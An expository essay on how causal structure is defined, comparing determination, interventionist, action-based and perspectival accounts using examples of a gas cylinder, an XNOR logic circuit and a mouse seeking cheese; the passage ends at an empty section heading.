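# How causal structure is defined in gases, machines and agents

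## What it means to say that one state causes another

The causal structure of a system is the pattern of which parts or properties affect which others. Doctors, engineers and economists look for causal structure because anyone who wants to change an outcome has to know what would change it, and a correlation is not enough to show that. Smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so the two are correlated, but treating bad breath does not prevent cancer. Ismael uses this example in *Causation in a Physical World* to explain the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued in 1912 that advanced science has no use for the notion of cause, since its laws are equations that connect the state of a system at one time with its state at another, and nothing in such an equation corresponds to the word "cause". Cartwright replied that equations of this kind cannot separate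 effective ways of getting something from ineffective ones, and both philosophers seem to have a point.

A gas, a machine and an animal are all physical systems, and people make causal claims about all three. The gas in this example starts in one half of a cylinder, behind a dividing wall. When someone pulls out the wall, the gas spreads until it fills the cylinder evenly. The machine is a small logic circuit, the simplest case in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). It has four inputs and three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs agree and 0 when they differ. The animal is a mouse from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). It starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right for a piece of cheese, which is usually on the right. The ground is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips and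 lands on the side it did not choose.

"A causes B" could mean at least three things here. In *determination*, the laws of nature carry any system in state A into state B. In *influence*, changing one quantity, X, would change another, Y. In *actual causation*, one particular event brought about another, as when someone says that pulling out the wall at noon made the gas spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes influence from actual causation with two examples: how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows, whereas the drought caused the famine. Physics most readily supplies determination, but that notion is too weak.

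### When the laws carry one state into another

A *microstate* is a complete physical description of a system at one time. For a gas of n molecules, it consists of 6n numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) writes φₜ(x) for the microstate that x evolves into after time t, and takes determinism to mean that every x has exactly one future and exactly one past. So in a closed system, one that nothing outside disturbs, the microstate at noon determines the microstate at one o'clock, and vice versa.

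Newton's laws for colliding particles also allow any motion to happen in reverse. *The Causal Second Law* (Gyenis, 2026) illustrates this with two identical boxes of gas. The gas in box A moves about for some seconds. The gas in box B starts with its molecules exactly where those in A ended up, but with every velocity reversed. After the same number of seconds, the molecules in B will have retraced the whole path and will be where those in A began.

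If "A causes B" meant only that A and the laws together fix B, the spread-out gas would cause the earlier, confined gas just as much as the confined gas causes the spread-out gas. Stipulating that causes come first would settle the direction without explaining it. It would also leave the arguably worse problem that determination doesn't single out any part of the earlier state as the cause. Only the entire earlier state fixes the later one, so the wall, the temperature and a stray molecule in the far corner all have the same standing. If even one molecule is left out, the laws no longer yield a definite result, because that molecule might have hit something.

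The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* also traces this difficulty to Russell. In a Newtonian world, where influences can travel at any speed, only the state of the whole universe at an earlier time guarantees an event. In a relativistic world, the guarantee requires the state of the entire region from which light could have reached the event. Russell concluded that the maxim "same cause, same effect" is either false, because something outside the listed cause could still interfere, or trivial, because a cause complete enough to rule out interference will probably never occur twice.

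*Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) treats an agent and its environment as two deterministic functions. One takes the state of the environment and an action, and returns a new state and an observation. The other takes an observation and the agent's memory, and returns an action and a new memory. Composing the two functions gives a single map from the total state (environment, action and memory) to the next total state. If the agent is a mouse, this map predicts everything the mouse will do, but does not by itself show whether it went right because of the cheese, something it remembered, or the ice.

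Perhaps the problem is the demand for complete states. *The Physical Foundations of Causation* accepts "same cause, same effect" for microstates and adds that the everyday notion of cause applies to macroscopic things, which correspond to groups of many microstates. Such a group is called a *macrostate* and consists of all the microstates that share, for example, a given pressure, volume and temperature. Swapping two molecules of the same kind changes the microstate but not the macrostate.

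Gyenis extends determination to such groups. He calls a cause *robust* when almost all the microstates that fit its description evolve, in some characteristic time, into microstates that fit the description of the effect. The laws in question preserve volume in the space of microstates, so the group for the effect must be at least as large as the group for the cause. Microstates with the gas spread through the cylinder take up far more volume than those with the gas in the left half, so only a tiny share of them can be on their way back there. The macrostate "spread out" therefore does not lead to the macrostate "confined", even though individual microstates can return to the left half. Gyenis adds that this does not prove that causes precede effects, since the definition does not rule out regularities in which a later macrostate determines an earlier one. As the descriptions become finer,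 down to single microstates, robust causation becomes plain determinism.

Macrostates do not identify *the* cause either. The macrostate with gas in the left half and the wall removed leads to a spread-out gas, while the one with the wall in place does not. We would ordinarily say that removing the wall was the cause, and comparing the two cases supports this. Gyenis takes this way of identifying a cause from an earlier analysis by Fazekas and colleagues, and remarks that statistical mechanics alone does not provide it. Asking what would have happened with the wall still in place shifts the analysis from determination to influence.

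### Variables, and what happens when someone sets them

A *variable* is a quantity that can take different values, such as whether the wall is present (1 or 0) or how hot the gas is. A *structural causal model*, or SCM, is a set of variables with an equation for each. The equation determines the variable's value from its direct causes and from noise, meaning influences that the model does not explain. Kenton and colleagues write the equation for a variable V as V = f(**V**, ε), where **V** is the set of variables in the model and ε is the noise. The function f is the *mechanism* of V. The *causal graph* of the model has an arrow from W to V whenever the equation for V actually depends on W.

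A causal model's equations hold only while the conditions it omits stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a structural causal model of a gas grill in which the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The model omits oxygen, so its equations hold only as long as there is enough of it.

Equations by themselves have no direction. The causal content comes from *interventions*. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding its usual equation while every other equation stays in force. (The philosopher James Woodward has set stricter conditions on what counts as an intervention.) The notation do(X = x) means deleting the equation for X and writing X = x in its place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) shows in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* why one has to know which equation belongs to which variable. Suppose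 Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. Setting Y to 0 replaces the equation for Y and gives Z = 1, whatever X is. The same two equations can be written as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1. The equation for Y is now the one containing Z, and replacing it with Y = 0 gives X = 0 and leaves Z undetermined. Pearl therefore defines Y as a cause of Z if, after the equation for Y is removed, the solution for Z still depends on the value substituted for Y.

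The circuit is a good example because it has no noise and few variables. It has four inputs, A1 to A4. One gate compares A1 with A2 and outputs B1, another compares A3 with A4 and outputs B2, and the last compares B1 with B2 and outputs C. With inputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the circuit can be run once as built and once with B2 forced to 1.

| Variable | Equation | Normal run | Under do(B2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
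| A1 | input | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | input | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | input | 0 | 0 |
| A4 | input | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | XNOR(A1, A2) | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | XNOR(A3, A4), replaced by 1 under the intervention | 0 | 1 |
| C | XNOR(B1, B2) | 0 | 1 |

Forcing B2 changes C but nothing upstream of B2. In the graph, the intervention cuts the arrows from A3 and A4 into B2 and keeps the arrow from B2 to C. If all four inputs were 0, forcing B2 to 1 would have no visible effect, because B2 would already be 1.

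The right-hand column also shows that if B2 had been 1 in that run, C would have been 1. A statement like this, about what would happen if something were different, is called a *counterfactual*. It does not follow that A4 would have been 0 if B2 had been 1. Reasoning back from a supposed change to its cause is legitimate, but an intervention is designed to block that inference.

### Seeing and doing

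Observing that B2 = 1 is different from setting it to 1. Suppose the four inputs are independent coin flips. Someone who sees B2 at 1 in the intact circuit can be certain that A3 and A4 agree. Clamping the wire at 1 gives no information about them, so the probability that they agree remains one half. Pearl's example is wet grass, which is evidence of rain to someone who finds it wet but not to someone who has just wet it with a hose.

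Observing a state and setting it can also imply different probabilities for the states downstream. If A1 and A2 are coin flips, A3 copies A1 and A4 copies A2, then B1 and B2 always agree, so C is always 1 and P(C = 1 | B2 = 0) = 1. But under do(B2 = 0), B1 still outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so P(C = 1 | do(B2 = 0)) = 1/2. Passive observation could not reveal that B2 influences C, because C never varies in the records.

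*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) follows Pearl in ordering these questions by what one must know to answer them. Predicting from observation requires only a probability distribution. Predicting the effect of an intervention also requires a causal graph, and answering counterfactuals about a particular case requires the mechanisms themselves. The circuit shows why the graph is not enough for counterfactuals. Replacing its three XNOR gates with AND gates would leave the arrows unchanged, but with the inputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, forcing B2 to 1 would then leave C at 0. Each step also requires stronger assumptions, and Beretta notes that many of them cannot be tested directly.

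### What brought about this particular event

Influence describes how one quantity depends on another across a range of cases, but not what caused the outcome in a particular case. Suppose the mouse chooses left, slips, lands on the right and finds the cheese. Choosing left is generally the worse choice. But if the mouse had chosen right and still slipped, it would have landed on the left and found no cheese, so on this occasion choosing left was one of the causes of its finding the cheese.

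The obvious test for actual causation is whether the effect would not have occurred without the cause. In the normal run of the circuit, flipping any single input or middle gate flips C, so all six count as causes of C being 0 and the test doesn't distinguish among them. The test can also miss causes. *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a terminally ill patient who dies when a clerical error leads to an overdose of morphine. The disease would have killed her without the overdose, yet almost everyone judges that the morphine caused her death. Philosophers call this pattern preemption.

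According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, more than forty years of debate have cast doubt on every simple analysis of particular causes in terms of counterfactuals. Hitchcock's *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021) recounts that Pearl alone offered three definitions within structural models, some of them developed with Joseph Halpern. One of their joint papers, *Causes and Explanations*, concedes that C may be a cause of E in one model but not in a closely related one, depending on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a merit because it lets people settle disagreements about causes by debating which model is better. That is reasonable in a courtroom, but less satisfying to someone who hoped that causes exist independently of the model.

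### Why a circuit has an obvious graph and a gas does not

Few people would dispute the graph of the circuit, because its gates are separate pieces of hardware. An engineer can remove one, clamp its output or swap it for an AND gate while the others go on working as before. Pearl borrows the economists' term *autonomy* for this independence of mechanisms. Because of it, engineers can use a circuit diagram, drawn to show normal operation, to predict the effects of manipulations that the designer never considered.

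A gas has no such parts. At the level of molecules, where one molecule goes next may depend on any other in its way, so the arrows would have to change with every collision. At the level of macrostates, a single law relates pressure, volume and temperature, and one can solve it for any of the three. No component of the gas takes in volume and temperature and puts out pressure. It is therefore hard to say what deleting "the equation for pressure" would mean physically, and Pearl's rewritten algebra has the same problem. Someone can, however, remove the wall without changing the laws that govern the molecules' motion.

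The mouse falls somewhere between the two. An experimenter can alter the cheese and the ice one at a time. But if the experimenter permanently moves the cheese to the left and the mouse learns of it, the mouse will choose differently. Changing one mechanism has then changed another, which autonomy rules out.

Even the circuit's graph depends partly on where the model's boundary is drawn. Whoever clamps B2 at 1 uses a voltage source that the model leaves out. If the model also included the source, the engineer and the room, it would again describe a closed system, in which every variable has its usual causes and nothing outside can set its value. Pearl accepts that if the model includes the entire universe, interventions disappear, and causality disappears with them. He illustrates this with Descartes' drawing of an eye and a hand. If the object is the system, the hand's movement causes a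 ray of light to change its angle, but if the brain is the system, the light causes the hand to move.

On one view of causation, causal claims are about what would change under manipulation, and its defenders have to explain whether such claims remain true where nobody could manipulate anything. On a second view, the line between manipulator and manipulated comes from an agent's viewpoint, which raises the question of how much causal structure would be left without agents. On a third, causes are physical processes, and its defenders need to find in those processes the direction that the equations of motion seem to lack. Defenders of all three views have to decide whether a gas still has a causal structure once its macroscopic quantities have stopped changing, and if so, whether that structure depends on how the gas reached that state. They also have to decide what to do when two sets of variables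 describe the same system equally well but yield different causal arrows. The answers affect more than gases, because some definitions of computation and agency rest on causal structure. If the arrows depend on the choice of variables, then whether a piece of matter is computing anything may depend on that choice too, as may the boundary between an agent, such as a mouse, and its environment.

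## Causes as what would change under a manipulation

According to *interventionism*, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The best-known version comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism* analyses Woodward's central definition, under which X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables **V**, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables in **V** stay fixed. The difficulty is saying which changes to X count as interventions.

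Suppose a piston closes a cylinder of gas, and a jacket surrounds the cylinder. Opening a valve lets steam into the jacket, which heats the gas. Does the temperature of the gas affect its pressure? Woodward also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, where he gives four conditions for an intervention. Applied to the valve, they are:

1. The valve alone fixes the temperature. If sunlight also warms the gas, the temperature still partly follows its usual causes.
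2. The valve does not affect the pressure by any route that bypasses the temperature. A faulty valve that let steam into the cylinder itself would add molecules, which would raise the pressure even at a constant temperature.
3. Nothing that moves the valve also affects the pressure by another route. A lever that opened the valve and pushed in the piston at the same time would break this condition.
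4. Other causes of the pressure keep their values, unless they lie on the path that runs through the temperature. If the seal happened to leak while the valve was open, the loss of gas would distort the result, even if the leak was a coincidence.

These conditions rule out common experimental mistakes. Patients may recover because being treated raises their hopes, even if the drug does nothing. An experimenter who watches the weather and sets a barometer's dial to match will find that the dial still predicts storms, although it does not cause them.

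The other variables have to stay fixed because effects can cancel out. Suppose the piston slides freely under a weight. Heating the gas raises its pressure, which lifts the piston until the pressure falls back to the level that supports the weight. No change in temperature alters the final pressure, so temperature is not what Woodward calls a *total* cause of it. But if someone clamps the piston, heating does raise the pressure, so temperature is a *direct* cause relative to a set of variables that includes volume. Geneticists face the same problem when they disable one group of genes and a second group takes over. To find out what the first group does, they keep the second switched off and vary the first.

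Two people with the same data can still disagree about causes. As with Pearl's rewritten equations, their models can fit the same measurements but differ about what would happen if someone set a variable. Under Woodward's definition, the model that gets those predictions right is the one that describes the causes.

### Why no experimenter is needed

The four conditions concern only what causes what and what varies with what, so an intervention does not need a person. A burst pipe that fills the jacket with steam can be as good an intervention as a person turning the valve. Scientists call events like the burst pipe natural experiments. A free human choice may still fail to be an intervention, as with the experimenter and the barometer. Woodward differs here from defenders of agency theories, who explain causation through the experience of bringing things about. Because he requires only a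 *possible* intervention, causal claims can also be true of the early universe, where no agent could have existed.

The definition therefore applies in the same form to gases, machines and animals. A stray current can force B2 to 1 in the logic circuit. A thaw that removes the ice under the mouse counts as an intervention on the ice with respect to where the mouse lands, provided the warmth does not also strengthen the smell of the cheese. The definition also partly answers the complaint that a gas has no component that takes in temperature and puts out pressure. Woodward's conditions constrain the valve but not the mechanism by which temperature affects pressure, so one can check them without finding such a component.

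### The circularity objection

Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions, which he defines in causal terms. He concedes that this rules out reducing causation to something non-causal, but denies that it makes the definition empty. To test whether temperature affects pressure, one must know some causal facts about the valve, such as that it controls the temperature and does not affect the pressure in any other way, but one need not already know whether temperature affects pressure. The definition also counts some omissions as causes. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure is a cause because watering would have made a difference. Theories that require a transfer of energy or some other conserved quantity from cause to effect do not count it as one.

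But "the valve controls the temperature" is a causal claim too. By Woodward's definition, testing it requires an intervention on the valve, and we need more causal knowledge to establish that this is an intervention. Baumgartner (2009) argues in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* that this regress never ends, so no finite number of steps could show whether even two variables are causally connected. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, accept that the analysis may still be correct, but find it mysterious how anyone could begin to acquire causal knowledge. They propose deriving the interventionist notion from a more primitive one based on agency. I think the regress is a serious problem for a theory of how people first learn about causes, but less so for a theory of what causal claims mean.

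Other critics propose avoiding the circle by replacing interventions with "miracles" in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, small imagined violations of the laws of nature that change X without changing anything else beforehand. Woodward replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, that without causal information it is unclear where to insert the miracle.

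*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives the objection a mathematical form and illustrates it with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else and gets the result she predicted, which she takes as confirmation. If an action counts as an intervention only when its result matches the model's prediction, every model that fits the undisturbed data will pass every test, including one in which B causes A.

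Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that four reasonable-looking rules together lead to this outcome:

- An action that produces the same distribution as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

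Refuting a causal model requires giving up at least one of these rules. For example, one could accept only actions that make a variable completely independent of its usual causes, and treat any result that no such action explains as evidence against the model.

Woodward's account avoids Sofia's mistake if people can check his conditions before they see the result. For the cylinder, they can check that the steam pipe leads to the jacket and not into the gas. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, call this "hardware analysis" and doubt that it solves the general problem. They imagine a box with knobs and voltmeters on the front. To find out which voltage a knob acts on, someone has to open the box and follow the wires, but following the wires between the voltages would be no harder. Other variables, such as a country's gross national product, have no wires to follow.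 Many policies raise gross national product, and it is unclear which of them intervene on the product itself and not on something else that affects employment.

### Interventions that nobody could carry out

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but intervening on it may be physically impossible. Moving the moon would take another massive body, whose gravity would also pull on the sea. Woodward replies that an intervention need not be physically possible, as long as a well-supported theory determines what would happen if it occurred. Newton's theory does this for the moon. By contrast, nobody has a coherent idea of what it would mean to change a raven into a lizard, so Woodward does not count that as a possible intervention.

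Some restriction on which interventions count seems worth keeping. Without a requirement that interventions be possible, we could set any variable in the equations, as Pearl's do-notation allows, but we would then tend to find causation wherever there is a law. For example, a conservation law relates the spins of two entangled particles, so setting one spin on paper changes the other. Yet nobody can use one particle to control the other, and most physicists deny that the relation is causal.

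It is less clear what to conclude about a causal claim when the intervention it requires is impossible in the relevant sense. According to Baumgartner, Woodward's 2003 definition makes such a claim false, whereas Woodward's 2008 paper treats it as ill-defined. One example is the claim that the temperature of a gas causes itself. Nothing can change the temperature without changing the temperature, so no intervention on it with respect to itself is possible. The 2003 definition makes this claim false, as nearly everyone would say it is, while the later reading makes it meaningless. But the later reading may fit "being a raven causes blackness" better, since many people find that claim unclear rather than false.

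The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger disputes Pearl's claim that causation disappears from a model of the whole universe, which has no outside from which to intervene. He argues that we can suppose the universe was in a different state at noon and use the laws to work out its state at one o'clock. That is right, but where the laws also fix the past, the calculation works equally well backwards, so it shows only that one state determines the other, not that it causes it. I think interventionists should accept Pearl's conclusion. It makes little difference to their account of a cylinder, since someone in the room around it can intervene, though it will disappoint anyone who hoped to find causation in the most fundamental description of the world.

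### Starting from a list of actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia respond to the circularity by starting with a set of *elementary actions* on a system, without saying which variable each action targets. They then define causal direction from the effects of those actions.

The motivating example is a ball track. A child places a ball at some height X on a slope, and two light barriers measure its speed Y at the bottom. An older child may choose greater heights, which changes the distribution P(X) but not P(Y | X), the probabilities of the speeds at each given height. Moving the light barriers changes P(Y | X) but not P(X). Each of these changes takes one simple action, but to change P(Y) while preserving P(X | Y), someone would have to change both the child's behaviour and the barriers, and match the two changes exactly.

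The definition generalises this asymmetry. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes P(X) and preserves P(Y | X), or preserves P(X) and changes P(Y | X). The definition does not use the word "intervention", but it assumes that some actions are more elementary than others. Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave the source of that distinction outside their theory. The distinction is obvious enough in the ball track, but in economics it may be as controversial as the causal claims themselves.

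### A robot and a row of dominoes

In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Taco Cohen describes an action *a* as a function, do(a), that takes each possible state of a system to a new state. A process, proc, then runs without interference and produces an outcome, so the composition proc ∘ do(a) gives the outcome of the action. In Cohen's example, a robot arm can place or remove dominoes, put barriers between them, and choose which one to push and in which direction. The process is to push that domino and wait until everything has fallen.

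Suppose the robot sets up six dominoes in a row and chooses to push the first. Only one outcome is possible, so the final state of any domino determines the final state of every other. Cohen therefore distinguishes determination from a mechanism, which is a rule of determination that still holds after many further actions. "Domino 5 falls if and only if domino 2 falls" stops being true when the robot removes domino 3. "Domino 5 falls if and only if domino 4 falls" remains true, and would also be true with a barrier between dominoes 1 and 2, so it is a better candidate for a mechanism.

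An action behaves as a *surgical* intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism and leaves the others intact. A barrier between dominoes 4 and 5 replaces the rule for domino 5 with "domino 5 stays standing". Domino 6 still falls if and only if domino 5 does. The order of such interventions does not matter when they target different variables, but a second intervention on the same variable overwrites the first. Pushing domino 6 backwards is not surgical, because it reverses all the arrows in the causal graph. No single graph therefore describes everything the robot can do with the row.

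Cohen shows that his framework can represent any structural causal model by making the state record which mechanism is active for each variable. The framework avoids the circularity because it defines mechanisms and interventions through functions and rules that continue to hold, without assuming any causal facts. But the result depends on which further actions a rule must hold under, and Cohen doesn't say how many count as "many". The framework also assumes a direction of time, since the process always follows the action. Cohen allows "virtual" actions that no agent can perform, such as removing the moon, but doesn't say which ones to admit.

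### One cylinder, two graphs

Janzing and Garrido Mejia also describe an urn of red and blue balls. A player can exchange a ball for one of the other colour, or add or remove a red ball. An exchange changes both counts but not their sum, whereas adding or removing a red ball changes only the red count. By their definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones.

The same reasoning applies to a cylinder with a wall across the middle. Let L and R be the amounts of gas on the left and right, each starting at 50 units. A pump can move gas through the wall, and a tap can add or release gas on one side.

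| Available actions | After pumping 10 units to the right | After adding 10 units through the tap | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump and right-hand tap | L = 40, R = 60 | L = 50, R = 60 | L → R |
| Pump and left-hand tap | L = 40, R = 60 | L = 60, R = 50 | R → L |

L and R are the amounts of gas to the left and right of the wall, and T is the total. When the tap is on the right, pumping changes L but preserves the rule R = T − L, while using the tap changes T, and therefore the rule, but not L. The causal arrow therefore runs from L to R. Moving the tap to the left reverses the arrow, although the gas, the wall and the pump are the same. Janzing and Garrido Mejia find that in a longer chain with many kinds of ball, moving a single pair of actions from one end to the other reverses every arrow.

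On this definition, causal direction is relative to a set of actions, and once those actions are settled, the physical system determines the direction. Another example is a hutch of rabbits, where the variables are the total food eaten and the food eaten per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes only the total, while an appetiser changes both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while providing more food changes both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit. The set of actions is the same in both cases, and the direction reverses because food is plentiful in one and short in the other.

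Under Woodward's definition, by contrast, neither L nor R causes the other in the cylinder. Both taps are *possible*, whichever one the owner has installed, and each changes the gas on its own side without affecting the other side. The pump is not an intervention on either L or R, because it changes both directly. This result seems better for two bodies of gas with a wall between them. Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition would also give no arrow if the list contained the pump and both taps, so the relativity in this example comes from leaving a possible action off the list.

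Woodward's 2003 definition is still relative to a set of variables, which has drawn criticism. *Interventionism Defended* responds to Michael Strevens's charge that interventionism makes causation depend on one's perspective. In 2008, Woodward removed the relativity from his broadest notion of cause, a change that *Variable relativity of causation is good* argues against.

For many variables, however, nobody can list all the possible actions, and some choice among them is unavoidable. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand positions carry a reward and one a penalty, while one of the right-hand positions carries a reward and two a penalty. Someone who normally picks a position at random might conclude that going left causes a reward with probability 2/3. To test this, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest counting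 only the *simplest* way of going left as an intervention. The causal model is correct if the simplest way is to choose at random among the three left-hand positions, but false if it is to take the fewest steps, because the person then always lands on the penalty.

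## The view that physics has no causes and agents supply them

In the example of the cylinder with a pump and a tap, the direction of the causal arrow depended on which actions were available. Some philosophers go further and hold that the basic laws of physics contain no causal arrows, and that arrows appear only from the viewpoint of creatures that deliberate and act. The first claim goes back to Russell, and one can accept it without the second.

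### Russell's case against causes

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, states the "law of causality" as precisely as he can before attacking it. For any event e₁, there is an event e₂ and a time interval τ such that, whenever e₁ occurs, e₂ follows after τ. His argument against it has four main steps:

1. The events must be able to recur, since a law about something that happens only once gives no information. "Putting a penny in the slot" must therefore cover pennies of any temperature.
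2. There must be a gap between cause and effect, because no two instants are next to each other. A cause that lasted right up to its effect would not help. If it changed while it lasted, only its final part would matter, and one could shrink that part for ever. If it did not change, it would be strange for it to do nothing for a while and then suddenly produce its effect. But during a gap, an earthquake can wreck the ticket machine, and a cause broad enough to rule that out will probably never recur.
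3. Advanced sciences do not use laws of this kind. The equations for bodies that attract one another by gravity relate whole states and single out no part as the cause.
4. These equations also run both ways in time, so they give the past no priority over the future.

Russell also tries to explain away the impression that causes determine effects and not the reverse. Drinking arsenic seems to determine a man's death, but his death does not seem to determine that he drank arsenic, because he could have died in many other ways. Russell argues that "death" is a loose description. If the effect is instead the whole state of the world five minutes after the dose, then "drinking arsenic" is the loose description, because it could lead to many such states.

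The first two steps show that laws without exceptions are hard to find among everyday events. But Russell accepts dependable regularities, such as stones breaking windows. These hold in "practically isolated" systems, where outside events that could interfere do not occur. A sealed cylinder is such a system for a while, and removing its wall is reliably followed by the gas spreading. The last two steps address determination but not influence. An antidote given after the dose can prevent the death, but it does not change whether the man drank arsenic. Choosing looser or tighter descriptions does not explain that difference.

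Russell observes that people mostly wish for things when they don't know the outcome, that they remember the past but not the future, and that their wishes about the future often come true. The contrast between a fixed past and an open future would then depend a good deal on the situation of the person wishing. Perspectivalists later developed a similar idea.

### Causes as approximations

Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, agrees with Russell about the basic laws but wants to keep causes as a useful approximation. He argues against "causal fundamentalism", the belief that cause and effect govern nature and that scientists in each field look for particular instances of them. He presents its defenders with a dilemma. If the principle of causality restricts the content of scientific theories, they have to name a restriction that holds in every science, and the historical candidates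 have failed. Newton thought it absurd that bodies could act on each other across empty space, yet physicists came to accept that they did so through gravity. Later, quantum theory undermined the idea that causes fix their effects. If the principle restricts nothing, then calling a science causal adds no information about the world.

One might expect at least Newton's mechanics to be safely causal. Norton's counterexample is a frictionless dome with a particle resting exactly on top. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has fallen by h = (2/3g)r^(3/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a particle of unit mass, Newton's second law then gives

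d²r/dt² = √r.

In one solution, the particle stays at r = 0 forever. In another, it stays there until some time T and then moves off according to r = (t − T)⁴/144. Differentiating twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals √r. T and the direction of travel are arbitrary, and the laws give no probability for when the motion starts. There is also no first instant of motion at which to look for a cause, because T is the last instant of rest. Norton makes this less mysterious by imagining someone sliding the particle up the dome with exactly enough speed to stop at the top. The same motion in reverse is a particle that sets off spontaneously.

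No real object has this shape, because the dome's curvature becomes infinite at the top. The example still shows that Newton's laws do not imply that every event has a cause. Interventionists do not need that principle, because they claim only that some changes would lead to others. For example, pushing the particle off the top would change where it went.

Norton compares causes to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists took heat to be. Heat is a form of energy, but when none of it turns into work, as when it travels along a metal bar, it behaves like a fluid whose amount stays constant. Caloric theory then gives good answers, and the modern theory of heat explains why. Norton suggests that causes are as real as caloric. People don't freely invent them, because a causal description works only if the underlying science has particular properties. In later work he adds that he does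 not dispute the many connections between things that science has discovered. His position is therefore milder than the word "folk" suggests, and compatible with true causal claims about a cylinder of gas.

### Why people who act need causes

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) accepts Russell's claim that causal laws do not follow from laws of association, which describe how often things occur together. But she argues that we cannot do without causal laws. Her main example is a letter from TIAA, which insured college teachers. TIAA told her that its policyholders lived longer on average than customers of commercial insurers, but that buying a policy would not make her live longer. The association is real, but it does not make buying a policy an effective way to prolong one's life.

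More detailed statistics do not remove the problem. Cartwright supposes that smoking causes heart disease, but that smokers also tend to exercise, which prevents heart disease. The following invented figures illustrate the risks of heart disease in this case.

| Group | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who do not exercise | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone, if 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers exercise | 13% | 27.5% |

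Smoking raises the risk in both groups, although smokers as a whole have less heart disease. To avoid being misled, we can compare people who are alike in other respects, but we need to know which respects matter. Cartwright discusses the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women. The gap in admission rates largely disappeared when researchers looked at each department separately, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. That was a reasonable defence, but it would not have been one if the gap had disappeared only when applicants were divided by roller-skating ability, which does not affect admission.

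Her rule is that C causes E if and only if C makes E more likely in every group whose members are alike in all other causes of E, leaving aside those that C itself brings about. To judge a strategy S for reaching a goal G, one takes each combination K of the other causes of G and weights it by how probable it is. The strategy is effective if

Σ P(G | S, K) P(K) > Σ P(G | K) P(K).

The word "causes" appears on both sides of the rule, so the rule does not define causation in other terms. Cartwright intends this, because nobody could pick the right combinations K without causal knowledge, and different choices of K give different verdicts on the same strategy. She also insists that the verdicts are objective. Canal builders discovered that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not, and this was true whether or not they wanted to stop it.

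This seems a decisive reply to anyone who would drop causal information altogether. But it doesn't show that the basic laws include causes, and Cartwright's examples all concern what someone could achieve by acting. So it is still possible that causal facts exist only in relation to agents.

### The viewpoint of an agent

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price made this suggestion in 1993. Price describes their "agency theory" as the view that the ordinary notions of cause and effect are essentially tied to people's ability to intervene in the world. They compared causation to colour, which depends partly on how human eyes work. Woodward objected that the theory made causation too subjective, and that they had not explained what it meant for people to "project" causes onto the world.

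In 2007 Price answered with a more careful version, *causal perspectivalism*, which *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) summarises and extends. Someone deciding whether to pull out the wall of the cylinder knows something about what the gas has done and little about what it will do, and the decision is still open. So the person treats the past as fixed, the decision as a variable set from outside, and the later behaviour of the gas as dependent on that decision. The equations of motion do not require this division. A creature that knew the future and deliberated about the past would use the same equations but draw its causal arrows from future to past. Price concludes that interventions are a "Trojan Horse" for anyone who believes in objective causes, because the idea of an intervention already contains the agent's orientation in time.

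Evans and colleagues add that the causal relations an agent can find depend on its body. An agent that can only emit and detect light will find causal relations only among optical variables. Scientific instruments let people find more, but people still have to be able to operate them and read their output. Agents with the same equipment in the same surroundings should agree about causes, and Evans and colleagues call this agreement objectivity.

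The theory may not fully account for how people use causal language. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that the link between agency and the concept of causation cannot fully describe when people use such language.

### A machine that learns what its actions do

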